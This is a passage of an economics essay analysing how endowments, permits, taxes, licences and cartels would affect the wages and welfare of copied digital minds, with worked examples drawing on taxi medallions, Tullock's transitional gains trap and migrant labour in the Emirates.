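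A population control here means any condition on creating a mind, including but not limited to a cap on numbers. Someone who dislikes quotas could still agree that makers should provide for their copies. But the dilemma leaves out laws about the treatment of existing copies, such as guaranteed time off or a ban on running copies in misery. If inspectors could enforce those laws, copies could multiply freely without employers working them as hard as possible. The case for controls is strongest if such laws are hard to enforce, or if giving a copy a good life costs much more than just running it.

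Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to prepare their population policy in advance. If the number of lawyers doubled every month, a law that took two years to pass would come too late to protect their wages.

### An endowment for each copy

Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring an endowment. Before creating a new mind, the maker would have to set aside enough money to guarantee it an adequate quality of life without further help.

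Suppose an adequate life for a copy of the lawyer costs 20 dollars an hour, and lawyers earn the unrestricted wage of 2 dollars. The endowment has to supply the other 18 dollars an hour, or about 157,700 dollars a year if the copy runs around the clock. If the copy lives on the interest and the money earns 5 per cent a year, the maker has to set aside about 3.2 million dollars. If it earns 50 per cent, which is conceivable in an economy growing as fast as the one in Hanson's 2001 model, about 315,000 dollars is enough.

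The sum depends even more on what counts as adequate:

| What the endowment provides | Cost per year (dollars) | Sum needed at 5 per cent (dollars) | Sum needed at 50 per cent (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs for 30 per cent free time, on a wage of 2 dollars | 5,256 | 105,000 | 10,500 |
| 18 dollars an hour on top of a wage of 2 dollars | 157,680 | 3.2 million | 315,000 |
| 20 dollars an hour even if the copy never finds work | 175,200 | 3.5 million | 350,000 |

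High returns make endowments cheap but risky. If the maker sets aside 315,000 dollars and the return then drops from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the endowment pays only 1.80 dollars an hour. A cautious government would base the required endowment on the lowest return it thought likely, even if this prevented many copies that would have done well.

The law would also have to specify how long a copy should be able to live. An employer who makes a copy for one day's work could provide it with 20 dollars an hour until it ends by adding 432 dollars to its wages. If that counted as adequate provision, the rule would favour the short lives that Bostrom and colleagues want to prevent. If every copy had to have enough to live on indefinitely, the employer would have to provide the full 3.2 million dollars for one day's work. A compromise would require only enough for the copy to retire at a slow running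 speed after the day's work, about 350 dollars.

### What an endowment does to wages

An endowment can raise a copy's income without raising its wage. To bring the income of all 10 million lawyers up to 20 dollars an hour while clients still paid 2, donors would need to give about 32 trillion dollars, assuming a 5 per cent annual return. The lawyers together earn about 175 billion dollars a year, so they could not fund this themselves.

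A quota, by contrast, raises the wage. If the law allows only 100,000 lawyers, clients pay 20 dollars an hour, and nobody has to set money aside. But the copies live well only if they keep their wages, and a copy that loses its job has nothing else to live on.

The endowment rule could still stop wages from falling, because few makers would give 3.2 million dollars away. An investor would profit only if he could collect more than 18 dollars an hour from the copy's work, which is possible only while the wage is above 20 dollars. Copying for profit would therefore stop at 100,000 lawyers, as it would under a quota of that size. A higher interest rate would not change this, because the smaller sum he set aside could still have earned him 18 dollars an hour.

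If the law banned makers from taking anything back from their copies, copying for profit would stop. Only people who wanted copies for their own sake, as parents want children, would go on making them. The wage could still fall, depending on how many copies these people were willing to endow, but the endowed copies wouldn't need wages to live on.

All this assumes that the rule takes effect before the copies are made. If 10 million lawyers are already at work, the rule doesn't help them, because it applies only to new copies. A quota of 100,000 would still raise the wage, but only by putting 9.9 million lawyers out of work.

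### Free copies in a growing economy

Bostrom and colleagues would relax the rule while the world economy is growing, allowing occasional "free" offspring, made without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. If there were 100,000 lawyers and the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, the relaxed rule would permit 5,000 free copies in the first year. If clients also became willing to pay 5 per cent more for the same number of lawyers, the wage would rise from 20 dollars to about 20.50.

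Tying the number of free copies to the size of the economy works less well when copies produce much of the growth themselves. If doubling both the number of copies and the amount of capital doubles output, as many economists assume, a population of copies that doubles every month can satisfy the rule. Average income wouldn't fall, but the average includes the income of people who own capital. In the growth models with these returns, a copy that owns nothing still earns only its running cost. To protect copies, the government would have to tie the number of free copies to wages instead.

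The rule would have more effect in Hanson's 2001 model, in which the number of machine workers more than doubles every year while output grows by 45 per cent. Limiting the growth in their number to 45 per cent would keep output per worker from falling.

### Bonds and the duties of makers

In their thought experiment about babies made from garden debris, Shulman and Bostrom mention two ways of restricting births. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs before creating the child, or the state might issue a fixed number of reproductive permits.

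Unlike an endowment, a bond can return to the maker whatever the copy doesn't need. Suppose the maker of a digital lawyer posts 3.2 million dollars at 5 per cent interest, and the copy, which works around the clock, may draw on the interest only to bring its wage up to 20 dollars an hour. At a wage of 15 dollars, the copy draws 43,800 dollars a year and the maker keeps the remaining 116,000 or so. At 20 dollars, the bond costs the maker only the chance to use the money for something else. If the wage falls to 2 dollars, the copy takes nearly all the interest.

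Makers might prefer to buy insurance, but an insurer would need reserves nearly as large as the bonds. Insurance is cheap when few policyholders claim at the same time, but copies of one lawyer have the same skills and compete for the same clients. When one can't earn a living, most of the others probably can't either.

Bostrom and Shulman say that if a digital mind has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, both the original developer and whoever starts a particular copy have a duty to consider its welfare. Both duties matter because the developer may never meet the people who run the copies. A company might scan one lawyer, and thousands of firms might later run her file. If only the company had duties, the firms could make copies without providing for them, and if only the firms did, the company could sell the file to anyone.

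They would also forbid using an AI for work without its informed consent, if it can give it. But they don't trust consent to protect digital minds, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". The lawyer in the earlier example who would accept 5 dollars an hour is such a mind. An endowment rule protects her copies because the maker must provide for them even if they would settle for less.

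Inspectors would have to find the copies to enforce any of these rules. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. This would be an enormous intrusion today, because people keep their private lives on the same machines. They suggest using a digital inspector that has full access to a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. Everyone could check the inspector's code. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

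A country that imposed these costs on copying would lose work to countries that didn't, and Bostrom and colleagues expect such competition to erode protections for digital workers. They say preventing a Malthusian outcome in an economy like the one Hanson describes would take global coordination.

### Boulding's birth licences

The idea of a reproductive permit is older than the debate about digital minds. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding, worried about human overpopulation, proposed a market in licences to have children. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes his proposal in full. Each girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population steady. The certificate would be divisible into tenths, which Boulding called "deci-children", and a woman would need ten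 of them for each legal child. With 22 tenths, she could have two children and sell the remaining two tenths, or buy eight more and have a third child.

Boulding expected rich people and people who loved children to buy licences from the poor, nuns and maiden aunts. He thought this would make incomes more equal over time, since the rich would spend their money on large families while the poor had few children and grew richer. If licences became very expensive, the government could help deserving people who couldn't afford them. He admitted that the idea mostly amused people.

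De la Croix and Gosseries describe how later writers tried to fix its practical problems. In 1975 David Heer suggested that the government buy back one licence for every unlicensed baby, and that it give a mother a replacement licence if her child died before eighteen. Herman Daly wanted girls to receive their certificates at birth, so that the family of a girl who died could inherit hers.

No country had tried tradable birth licences when de la Croix and Gosseries wrote, but governments used similar permits to control fishing, milk production and air pollution. The American market in emission rights, set up in 1990, was working fairly efficiently within four years.

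### A model of tradable birth rights

De la Croix and Gosseries wanted to know whether such a market would hurt the poor. In their model there are two groups of adults, unskilled and skilled, who differ only in their wage. Each adult chooses how much to consume (*c*), how many children to have (*n*) and how much to spend on each child's education (*e*), so as to maximise

ln *c* + γ ln(*n* × π)

where γ measures how much parents care about children and π is the probability that a child becomes skilled. This probability is

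π = τ × (θ + *e*)^η

Here θ is the schooling that every child gets free, and η measures how much education helps. The term τ is higher for children of skilled parents. Raising a child takes a fixed fraction φ of a parent's time, so consumption is

*c* = *w*(1 − φ*n*) − *ne*

where *w* is the wage. Time is more valuable to skilled parents, so they have fewer children and spend more on educating each one.

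Birth permits add the price of a permit to the cost of each child. Suppose every family receives two permits, and that without the scheme a poor family would have three children and a rich family one. If a permit costs 100 dollars, the poor family probably still has three children and buys its third permit from the rich family, so money goes from poor to rich. If a permit costs 20,000 dollars, the poor family may have one child and sell its spare permit to a rich family that wants three.

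The model gives a price at which this switch happens. If both groups pay for some schooling and each family receives permits for *a* children, poorer families have more children as long as permits cost less than

θ / (1 − φ*a*)

Above this price, richer families have more children than poorer ones. De la Croix and Gosseries therefore find that cheap permits redistribute money to the rich, while expensive ones redistribute it to the poor. In countries that want more births, the government could instead issue tradable exemptions from having children, which would benefit the poor.

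Permits also raise the average education of the next generation. Each child costs more whether or not its parents educate it, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Policies that encourage births have the opposite effect. The journal version, *Population policy through tradable procreation entitlements* (2009), reaches the same conclusions.

For a worldwide scheme, de la Croix and Gosseries compare giving every country the same number of permits per person with giving more to countries that already have higher birth rates. The second method would redistribute more to poor countries, because they have more children. A similar rule for digital minds would give the most permits to whichever countries had made the most copies by the time the permits were issued, so countries that expected the rule would rush to make more copies beforehand.

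### Permits for copies

Parents in the model want children for their own sake, while someone who pays for a copy of a lawyer mostly wants a return. If the law allows 100,000 lawyers, each copy earns 18 dollars an hour more than it costs to run, and investors bid up the price of permits until renting one costs 18 dollars an hour. At 5 per cent interest, buying a permit outright would cost about 3.2 million dollars. The endowment rule requires the same sum, but the money goes to the copy instead of the permit's previous owner. If the government gave permits to the copies, they could keep the 18 dollars an hour.

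The effect on education doesn't carry over, because copies need no schooling of their own. But permits do make extra work from each copy more valuable. A copy that drafts 10 per cent more contracts than its competitors brings in an extra 20 cents an hour at a wage of 2 dollars, and 2 dollars at a wage of 20. At the higher wage, an owner would have ten times as much to gain from cutting a copy's rest or keeping it anxious, so a quota needs rules about treatment at least as much as free copying does.

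The permits would also have to limit running time, measured at normal speed. If they only counted minds, a firm could run one lawyer a thousand times faster and get the work of a thousand lawyers on a single permit. Boulding's tenths of a licence would be useful, since a copy with a tenth of a permit could run at a tenth of normal speed.

But a permit for running time doesn't stop an owner from deleting a copy and using the permit for a newer edition. To discourage this, the government could also require a licence for each new copy. The licence would end when the copy was deleted, so the owner would have to buy another to replace the mind. If an owner lost a copy by accident, the government could replace the licence for free, as Heer proposed for mothers whose children died. Inspectors would then have to work out which deletions were accidental.

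Heer's proposal for unlicensed babies would work for copies too. If the government discovered 1,000 illegal copies working as lawyers and didn't want to shut them down, it could rent 1,000 permits and leave them unused. This would cost 18,000 dollars an hour and keep the wage at 20 dollars. It would also give people a reason to make illegal copies, unless the government made their owners pay.

### Taxing copies

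Hanson would rather have no restrictions, but in 1994 he advised that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He argued that wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads, so everyone could gain. Identifying the losers would be difficult, and he noted that political systems have often failed to find such bargains.

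In the lawyer example, a tax on every hour a copy runs has these effects:

| Tax per hour (dollars) | Lawyers at work | Hourly wage before tax (dollars) | Left after tax (dollars) | Revenue per hour (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 4 | 2 | 5 million |
| 8 | 400,000 | 10 | 2 | 3.2 million |
| 18 | 100,000 | 20 | 2 | 1.8 million |

A tax of 2 dollars raises the most money. Paying each of the original 1,000 lawyers the 200 dollars an hour they used to earn would take only 4 per cent of that revenue, so Hanson's bargain is easily affordable here. An 18-dollar tax limits the lawyers to 100,000, as a quota would, but the government gets the money that would otherwise go to permit owners.

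None of these taxes makes the copies better off, because backers keep making copies until each one's income after tax just covers its running cost. Sharing the revenue equally among the copies wouldn't solve this. If each copy paid 2 dollars and got 2 dollars back, making copies would be as profitable as before, and their number would return to 10 million. The revenue could raise their incomes only if something else limited how many copies could claim it.

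Hanson pointed out in a footnote that, counting each copy separately, this tax would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich". That is true of who hands over the money, but in the example each working copy has 2 dollars an hour left with or without the tax, once the number of copies has adjusted. Clients bear the cost through more expensive contracts, and fewer copies are made. The copies do suffer during the adjustment. If the government imposed the tax on 10 million lawyers who were already at work, they couldn't pay it, and 7.5 million would have to stop before the wage rose enough to support the others.

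The tax looks different if we count income by clan. If all 10 million lawyers belong to one clan, the clan earns 20 million dollars an hour in total, far more than any human lawyer who might receive the proceeds.

Hanson also warned that taxing uploads especially heavily or treating them as property could provoke a revolt. He thought the best way to keep the peace was to let them live, work and trade among ordinary people. A tax that held the lawyers at 100,000 would take nine-tenths of their pay.

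## Who keeps the gains when the number of workers is capped

A tax and a quota can both hold the number of lawyers at 100,000 and the wage at 20 dollars an hour, but the gains go to different people. In either case each copy earns 18 dollars an hour more than it costs to run, or 1.8 million dollars an hour for all of them. The limit creates this rent, but who receives it depends on other rules, such as who may hold a permit and whether a copy can leave its employer.

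The cap makes clients lose ten times as much as it creates in rent. When 10 million lawyers work for 2 dollars an hour, clients pay 20 million dollars an hour for work they value at 40 million, a gain of 20 million. When 100,000 lawyers charge 20 dollars, clients pay 2 million for work they value at 4 million, a gain of 2 million. Of the 18 million they lose, 1.8 million becomes rent. The other 16.2 million goes to nobody, because it was the benefit of contracts that nobody drafts any more. If someone other than the copies collects the rent, each copy still lives on 2 dollars an hour, even though clients are much worse off.

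### Six possible claimants

| Claimant | How the claimant could collect the 18 dollars |
|---|---|
| The copy | Holds its own permit and keeps its wage |
| The original | Agrees to be copied only if the copy hands over part of its wage |
| The owner of the stored mind | Charges a fee for every hour that the file runs |
| The owner of the hardware | Raises the rent on a machine that the copy can't leave |
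| The permit holder | Rents out the permit |
| The state | Auctions permits or taxes running time |

The rent goes to whoever controls something the others can't get elsewhere, which under a quota means the permits, since most other things are plentiful. An original who asks for 5 dollars an hour loses the business to another emulated lawyer who asks for less. If factories have already built machines for 10 million lawyers and only 100,000 may run, the machines' owners have to compete for tenants. The owner of a stored mind can charge extra only if that mind is better than its rivals, and even a lawyer who drafts 10 per cent more contracts than the others could bring in a fee of at most 2 dollars an hour.

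The copy has the weakest bargaining position, since a backer who dislikes its demands can start another one from the same file. Unless the law gives it something the backer needs, such as the permit, it will get little more than its running cost. One firm could also own the file, the machine and the permit, in which case the copy could not use competition between owners to get better terms.

### New York's taxi medallions

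New York limits the number of yellow taxis by requiring each to have a medallion, a licence that its owner can sell or rent out. The cap applies to cabs rather than drivers, and many more people can drive a cab than can afford to buy a medallion. Drivers therefore compete to rent medallions, and the rent goes to the owners.

In New York City, a taxi medallion is the permit to run one cab. ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction* describes the city's sale of 100 pairs for wheelchair-accessible cabs. The highest bid for such a pair at the previous auction, in 2008, had been a little over 1.3 million dollars. In October 2014 the average individual medallion sold for 872,000 dollars, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). That was 17 per cent below the peak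 of spring 2013, which works out to about 1.05 million dollars. Investors would not have paid so much unless they expected to keep a large part of what a cab took in.

Then companies such as Uber put cars on the road that needed no medallion. The average medallion price fell to 79,106 dollars in May 2021 and recovered to 137,330 dollars a year later, according to city sales data that Daus cites in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. A medallion bought at the peak had lost more than 90 per cent of its value by 2021. *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) gave a price of 115,000 dollars.

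Most drivers don't own their cabs. Many lease because they can't afford the upfront cost of a car and a medallion, according to Infobae's *Nueva York evalúa aumentar la tarifa de los taxis amarillos* (2026). In December 2022 the city raised fares by about 23 per cent, the first increase in a decade. By May 2026 lease fees had risen by 32 per cent, according to World Journal's *黃色計程車 營運成本4年漲16% 司機年收估沒6萬*, which summarises a city report. Total costs rose by 24 per cent for drivers who lease, but fell by about 6 per cent for those who own both car and medallion. Full-time drivers now take in about 87,100 dollars a year in fares and tips, and have between 40,000 and 58,000 left before tax after their main expenses.

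These figures show that a driver who leases can lose a large part of a fare increase to the people who supply the cab. They don't prove that the leasing companies kept the increase as profit, because cars and insurance also became much more expensive. They are also a poor guide to 2013, since a medallion that costs 115,000 dollars can't be earning its owner much rent.

The city also limits licences for app drivers' cars, but since 2019 it has set their minimum pay per mile and per minute, which it has raised eight times. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) reports that the drivers' median gross earnings were between 1,100 and 1,400 dollars a week in the year to January 2026. That would be 57,000 to 73,000 dollars over a full year, but Infobae puts the average for those who lease their cars below 50,000 after costs. A pay rule can direct money to the worker, but it doesn't stop suppliers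 from charging more.

### Tullock's transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) that protecting an industry enriches the people who are in it when the protection starts. The price of entry then rises until it equals the value of the protection, so later entrants earn only a normal return. Tullock used this to explain why members of protected industries so often do no better than everyone else. Ending the protection would still cost later entrants a great deal. His main illustration was taxi medallions, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*.

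Suppose the government gives away 100,000 permits for emulated lawyers, and the owners can sell them for about 3.2 million dollars each. An emulated lawyer who borrows that sum at 5 per cent to buy a permit pays 18 dollars an hour in interest. If she charges clients 20 dollars an hour, she has 2 dollars an hour left to cover her running costs. She would have had the same amount without a limit, so all the gain goes to the permit's first owner.

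If the government then abolishes the limit, the wage falls to 2 dollars and the permit becomes worthless, but she still owes 3.2 million. She will therefore defend the limit even though she gains nothing from it. Carden and Moore (2025) note that Tullock used this reasoning to explain why people fight to keep privileges that earn them no more than a competitive return.

In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) doubted that a city could escape the problem by phasing out its limit on taxis, and asked who would buy a licence certain to lose value. He thought New York couldn't deregulate its taxis without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. Dublin, which was very short of taxis, gave new licences to the established operators to sell to newcomers. Kay called this ingenious but thought it only moderated the problem.

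Dublin's method would work fairly well with the demand curve in the lawyer example. If the government gave every owner a second permit, the number of lawyers would double to 200,000 and the wage would fall to 14.14 dollars. Each owner would collect 12.14 dollars on each of two permits, about 24 dollars in total instead of 18. Owners would keep gaining from extra permits until there were 2.5 million lawyers. This depends on clients buying much more legal work when it gets cheaper. If they didn't, owners would lose money and oppose the change.

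New York's medallion owners got no such compensation when ride-hailing apps arrived. Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, reports that at least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 as medallion values collapsed. A copy that had borrowed to buy its permit would face the same ruin if a later government relaxed the limit, and its creditors might be able to switch it off.

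### Licences that belong to the worker

A licence to practise law or medicine belongs to one person, who can't sell it and keeps it when she changes jobs. Limiting the number of workers raises their pay, but an employer can't collect that extra income by owning her licence, as a taxi fleet can by owning medallions. This makes an occupational licence a better model than a medallion for protecting copies.

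But newcomers may still give up as much as the rent is worth before they receive it, by spending years in study instead of paying cash. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, made this argument about university degrees. The first students at South Carolina's state university learned Latin and Greek, which had no commercial value, but the degree marked them as upper class when few people had one. More and more people enrolled, until the marginal student gained nothing by studying instead of going to work. Tullock thought statistical studies of the return to education fitted this account, but he gave no estimate of his own.

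Suppose a licence raises a worker's pay by 10,000 dollars a year for thirty years. At 5 per cent interest, the raise is worth about 154,000 dollars on the day she qualifies. If anyone can qualify by studying, people will keep entering until fees and lost wages use up most of that sum. If the profession admits only a fixed number each year, candidates may spend nearly as much competing for the places. Those who pass easily keep more of the gain than those who barely pass.

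An examination would not limit the number of copies, because every copy made from a lawyer after she passes knows everything she knew on the day of the exam. Licences could limit numbers only if each one named a single copy and the state issued a fixed number. Copies couldn't then get in by studying harder, so they would most likely compete for places by offering their backers a larger share of their future wages.

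### Workers who can't change employer

A worker who holds her own licence gains little from it if only one employer will let her use it. For example, the United Arab Emirates' migrant population grew from 1.3 million in 1990 to 7.8 million in 2013, but the country used to tie each migrant worker to one employer. When their contracts ended, usually after three years, workers who wanted to join another firm needed a "No-Objection Certificate" from the old one, and some employers reportedly charged for it. Without the certificate, they had to renew their contracts or leave the country for at least six months.

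In January 2011 the government dropped this requirement for workers whose contracts had expired. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, used the change as a natural experiment. They matched the labour ministry's contract records with monthly pay data from a large payroll company, and compared workers whose contracts ran out before and after the reform. Because the contracts had a standard length, chance largely determined which group a worker fell into.

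Workers whose contracts expired after the reform saw their real earnings rise by over 10 per cent. The share who changed employer more than doubled, but it was still less than 1 per cent a month. Firms also kept more workers, because fewer workers left the country. Most workers therefore gained without changing jobs, since their employers now had to pay enough to keep them.

Naidu and colleagues treat this as a fall in monopsony power, the power of an employer who faces little competition for workers. They estimate that firms had been paying existing migrants about 56 per cent of their marginal product, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73 per cent. A 10 per cent pay rise would take a worker from 56 to about 62 per cent if his marginal product stayed the same. Either way, the employer kept a large share, partly because workers still couldn't leave in the middle of a contract.

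Migrants who had not yet arrived did worse, because firms hired fewer of them and paid them less at the start. The published version, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016), reports the same pattern. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shing-Yi Wang described a trade-off between how open a country is to new migrants and how well it treats those who have arrived. The economist Glen Weyl had argued in 2014 that this trade-off made the Gulf's restrictions desirable, since migrants earn far more there than at home.

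Weyl's argument is much weaker for copies under a binding limit. If copies kept 15 of the 18 dollars, a backer would still make 3 dollars an hour on each and would fill all 100,000 places. The limit has already excluded the extra copies, so treating copies better would exclude no more until the backer's share fell to nothing.

The estimate for guest workers in the United States is similar but smaller. *Monopsony power and guest worker programs* found that skilled workers on H-1B visas earned about 13 per cent less where a single employer dominated the market than where many competed. A simulation suggested that such an employer could have pushed wages down by 47 per cent, so employers don't seem to use all their power.

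Middlemen can also take a share of the gains. According to CDEP's *Unraveling the Market Structure Behind International Migration*, workers arrive in the Emirates in debt to the brokers who found them their jobs. By preliminary estimates, the brokers take a quarter of what a migrant earns in two years. A copy might owe similar fees to whoever obtained its permit, arranged its loan or found its first client.

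### Clans as cartels

Clans, as well as governments, could limit copying. A clan that has paid to train its members can recover the money only if their wage exceeds their running cost. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans might keep the wage up by centralising decisions about copying, so that individual copies could no longer copy themselves. In other clans, informal arrangements might be enough.

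A clan that controlled all the contract lawyers would still make many more than 100,000. It would add copies as long as each one earned more above its running cost than the others lost through the lower wage. At 2.5 million lawyers, the wage is 4 dollars. One more copy would earn 2 dollars above its running cost and cost the rest of the clan 2 dollars, so the clan stops there. With several clans, each counts only the losses to its own members and so makes more copies. If each clan chooses the number that is best for itself, given what the others do, the results are:

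| Rival clans of equal size | Hourly wage (dollars) | Lawyers at work | Total rent (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.6 million | 3.8 million |
| 5 | 2.22 | 8.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 2.11 | 9.0 million | 0.95 million |

The single clan collects almost three times as much rent as a legal limit of 100,000 would create, but splits it among 25 times as many members, so each would get at most 2 dollars an hour of it instead of 18. A clan would choose a wage of 20 dollars only if clients were much less sensitive to price, with a 1 per cent wage cut bringing in about 1.1 per cent more work instead of 2 per cent.

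Even the wage of 4 dollars would be hard to maintain. If training a rival lawyer costs a million dollars, a newcomer could recover that with fifty copies, each earning 2 dollars an hour above running cost for 10,000 hours. A cartel would last longest in a speciality that is too small to repay a second clan's training costs, or that few people have the talent for.

Several clans could agree to act as one, but each would be tempted to cheat. If ten clans agree to run 250,000 lawyers each and one secretly doubles its number, the wage drops from 4 dollars an hour to 3.81. The cheat's rent rises from 500,000 dollars an hour to about 907,000, while each of the others loses about 9 per cent of its rent. The same temptation exists within a single clan of 2.5 million, where a member who makes a copy for its own profit gains 2 dollars an hour and all its relatives share the loss.

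Shulman describes a kind of clan that might overcome this, a "superorganism" of related emulations who would sacrifice themselves for its aims. Such a group could avoid making too many copies and collect the full profit without help from the courts. Members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences could change their loyalties, and fresh copies of the same saved state would replace them. Shulman also imagines teams drawn from rival superorganisms that jointly police a treaty between them. Such teams could presumably police a price agreement too.

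Whether such clans would form depends on finding capable people who don't mind being deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. He admits that the survey asked about a person's own future, and that a copy facing deletion would have to take the same view of its siblings. He calls his paper a "very brief sketch", and nobody has direct evidence of how copies would feel.

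A superorganism would be better than other clans at keeping the price of its labor up, but it would probably pay its members less. Shulman expects it to spend the profit on experiments to improve its workers or on other projects. A member that works for an hour at peak alertness and then disappears has no use for 2 dollars of rent. If a member cares only about the group's aims, it may still get what it wants, and whether its life is good then depends on whether satisfying desires is enough to make a life good.

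One theft could break any of these cartels. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. Shulman thought the incentive to steal uploads would be greater than for any software today, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software. A member could also sell its own file to a rival. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting an AI's ability to sell the valuable intellectual property it embodies, since otherwise nobody would invest in training it.

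Bostrom and Shulman also expect new coordination technology to help companies form cartels and resist regulation, though a government could use the same technology to suppress them. A superorganism spread over several countries might survive action by any one of them. A government that wanted copies to be well paid would have little reason to rely on clans, because even a successful cartel in the lawyer example leaves the wage at 4 dollars.

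### How to leave the rent with the copy

The simplest protection is to issue the permit to the copy, not to its employer, its machine or its clan. The copy must not be allowed to sell the permit, rent it out or use it as security for a loan. Otherwise the first generation could sell its permits and leave every later one in Tullock's trap. When the copy ends, the permit would return to the state, which would issue it to a new copy, so an owner would gain nothing by deleting a copy to free its place.

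An auction of permits would not work, even if the state gave the proceeds back to the copies, because bidders would raise their bids by the refund they expected with each permit. Tullock discusses a related problem in Alaska, which considered paying out its oil revenue in cash until officials realised that any American could move there to collect it. He suggested giving the people living there at the time transferable certificates, each worth a fixed share of future revenue. Similar certificates would protect existing copies, but copies made later would get nothing. A lottery for places avoids the bidding, provided that the winners can't sell their places.

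The hardest part is limiting the debts that a copy takes on before it exists. The original signs the contract, and the copy wakes up with the memory of agreeing to it. If thousands of originals compete for places for their copies, a backer can choose whoever promises the largest share of the wage. The law would therefore have to cancel any promise above a set amount, which could be quite small. A million dollars of training, spread over a hundred copies that work 10,000 hours each, costs a dollar an hour. Energy and cooling cost another dollar, so a copy that earns 20 dollars an hour has 18 left and can repay a 10,000-dollar machine in about 560 hours. Backers could recover their costs, and once the machine was repaid, the copy would keep about 17 dollars an hour, even if it saved a dollar an hour for its next machine.

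The copy also needs to be able to leave and have another machine to run on. The Emirates' reform suggests that employers would pay more even if few copies left. A right to leave conflicts with the rule that a copy may not sell its own file, since a copy that moves to a rival takes its file with it. A law could allow the move if the old instance stops and the new employer makes no further copies.

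None of this would stop a copy from giving its wages away. However well the law protected it from its employer, a loyal member of a superorganism might hand over everything it earned above its running cost. The state could issue only one permit per clan to keep any clan from filling many of the places with such members, but it could not make a copy spend the money on itself.

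## A limit on emulations while other AI workers can be copied freely

A permit that belongs to the copy protects its pay only as long as clients can't get the same work done without a copy. Suppose the law limits emulated lawyers to 100,000 but lets anyone start as many AI workers as they like to draft contracts. "AI workers" here means AI systems that weren't made by copying a brain.

### The ceiling on the wage

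If an AI worker can do everything the lawyer does and costs 5 dollars an hour to run, no client will pay an emulation more than 5 dollars. At that price clients want 1.6 million lawyers, so they hire 1.5 million AI workers alongside the 100,000 emulations. The emulations' hourly wage falls from 20 dollars to 5, and the rent on each falls from 18 dollars to 3. The price of a permit drops from about 3.2 million dollars to about 526,000, much as ride-hailing apps brought down the price of New York's taxi medallions.

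A tighter limit would not bring the wage back up. If the government allowed only 50,000 emulations, clients would hire 50,000 more AI workers and still pay 5 dollars an hour. Without a limit, emulations would multiply until there were 10 million of them earning 2 dollars an hour, and nobody would pay 5 dollars for an AI worker. So the limit raises the emulations' wage by 3 dollars and gives most of the remaining work to AI.

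Emulations can't earn a living when AI workers cost 1 dollar an hour. Clients hire 40 million AI workers, and an emulation that matched their price would lose a dollar for every hour it ran. It could live only on savings or other people's money. The limit on copying no longer affects wages, because nobody would pay to make another emulated lawyer even without the limit.

The emulations' wage therefore equals the AI worker's cost whenever that cost is between 2 and 20 dollars. If the cost is above 20, clients don't use AI and the limit works as before. The relevant cost is that of the finished contract. If an AI worker runs for 1 dollar an hour but needs eight hours to draft a contract that an emulation drafts in one, it limits the emulation's wage to 8 dollars.

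There are reasons to expect other AI workers to become cheaper than emulations. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, points out that humans did not evolve to be productive in a modern economy. They tire, are often lazy, and have poor memory and concentration for the tasks employers now need done. He concludes that an AI without these faults would produce more per unit of energy even on hardware no more efficient than a brain. Emulations would share these faults, although an employer could avoid some of them by always starting copies from a rested state. An emulation also has to run the parts of the brain that evolved for balance and finding food, which don't help with tasks such as drafting contracts.

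### AI workers that can't do the whole job

AI workers and emulations may be good at different things. Economists measure how easily buyers can swap one kind of worker for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 5 and emulations become 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI, clients use about 5 per cent more AI workers for each emulation. In a standard model, the wages are related like this:

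*w* / *a* = *b* × (*M* / *E*)^(1/σ)

Here *w* is the emulations' wage, *a* is the hourly cost of an AI worker, *M* and *E* are the numbers of AI workers and emulations, and *b* is how much more clients would pay for an emulation if there were equally many of each. The limit fixes *E*, and free copying fixes *a* because firms add AI workers until each earns only what it costs.

Suppose *b* is 1 and clients want as much legal work at each price as before. If σ is 5 and AI costs 5 dollars, clients hire nearly 15 AI workers for each emulation. An emulation then earns about 1.7 times as much as an AI worker costs, or 8.56 dollars. Other values give these wages for 100,000 emulations:

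| Elasticity of substitution | Wage if AI costs 5 dollars | Wage if AI costs 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5.00 | no paid work |
| 10 | 6.55 | 2.00, with only 39,000 emulations in work |
| 5 | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1.5 | about 39 | about 59 |

When other AI gets cheaper, clients use it to replace some emulations, which lowers emulations' wage. But clients also order more legal work because it costs less, and some of that work needs an emulation. In the lawyer example, a 1 per cent cut in the price of legal work brings in about 2 per cent more of it, so the two effects cancel when σ is 2. When σ is below 2, emulations gain from cheaper AI, and a limit on their number makes them very well paid.

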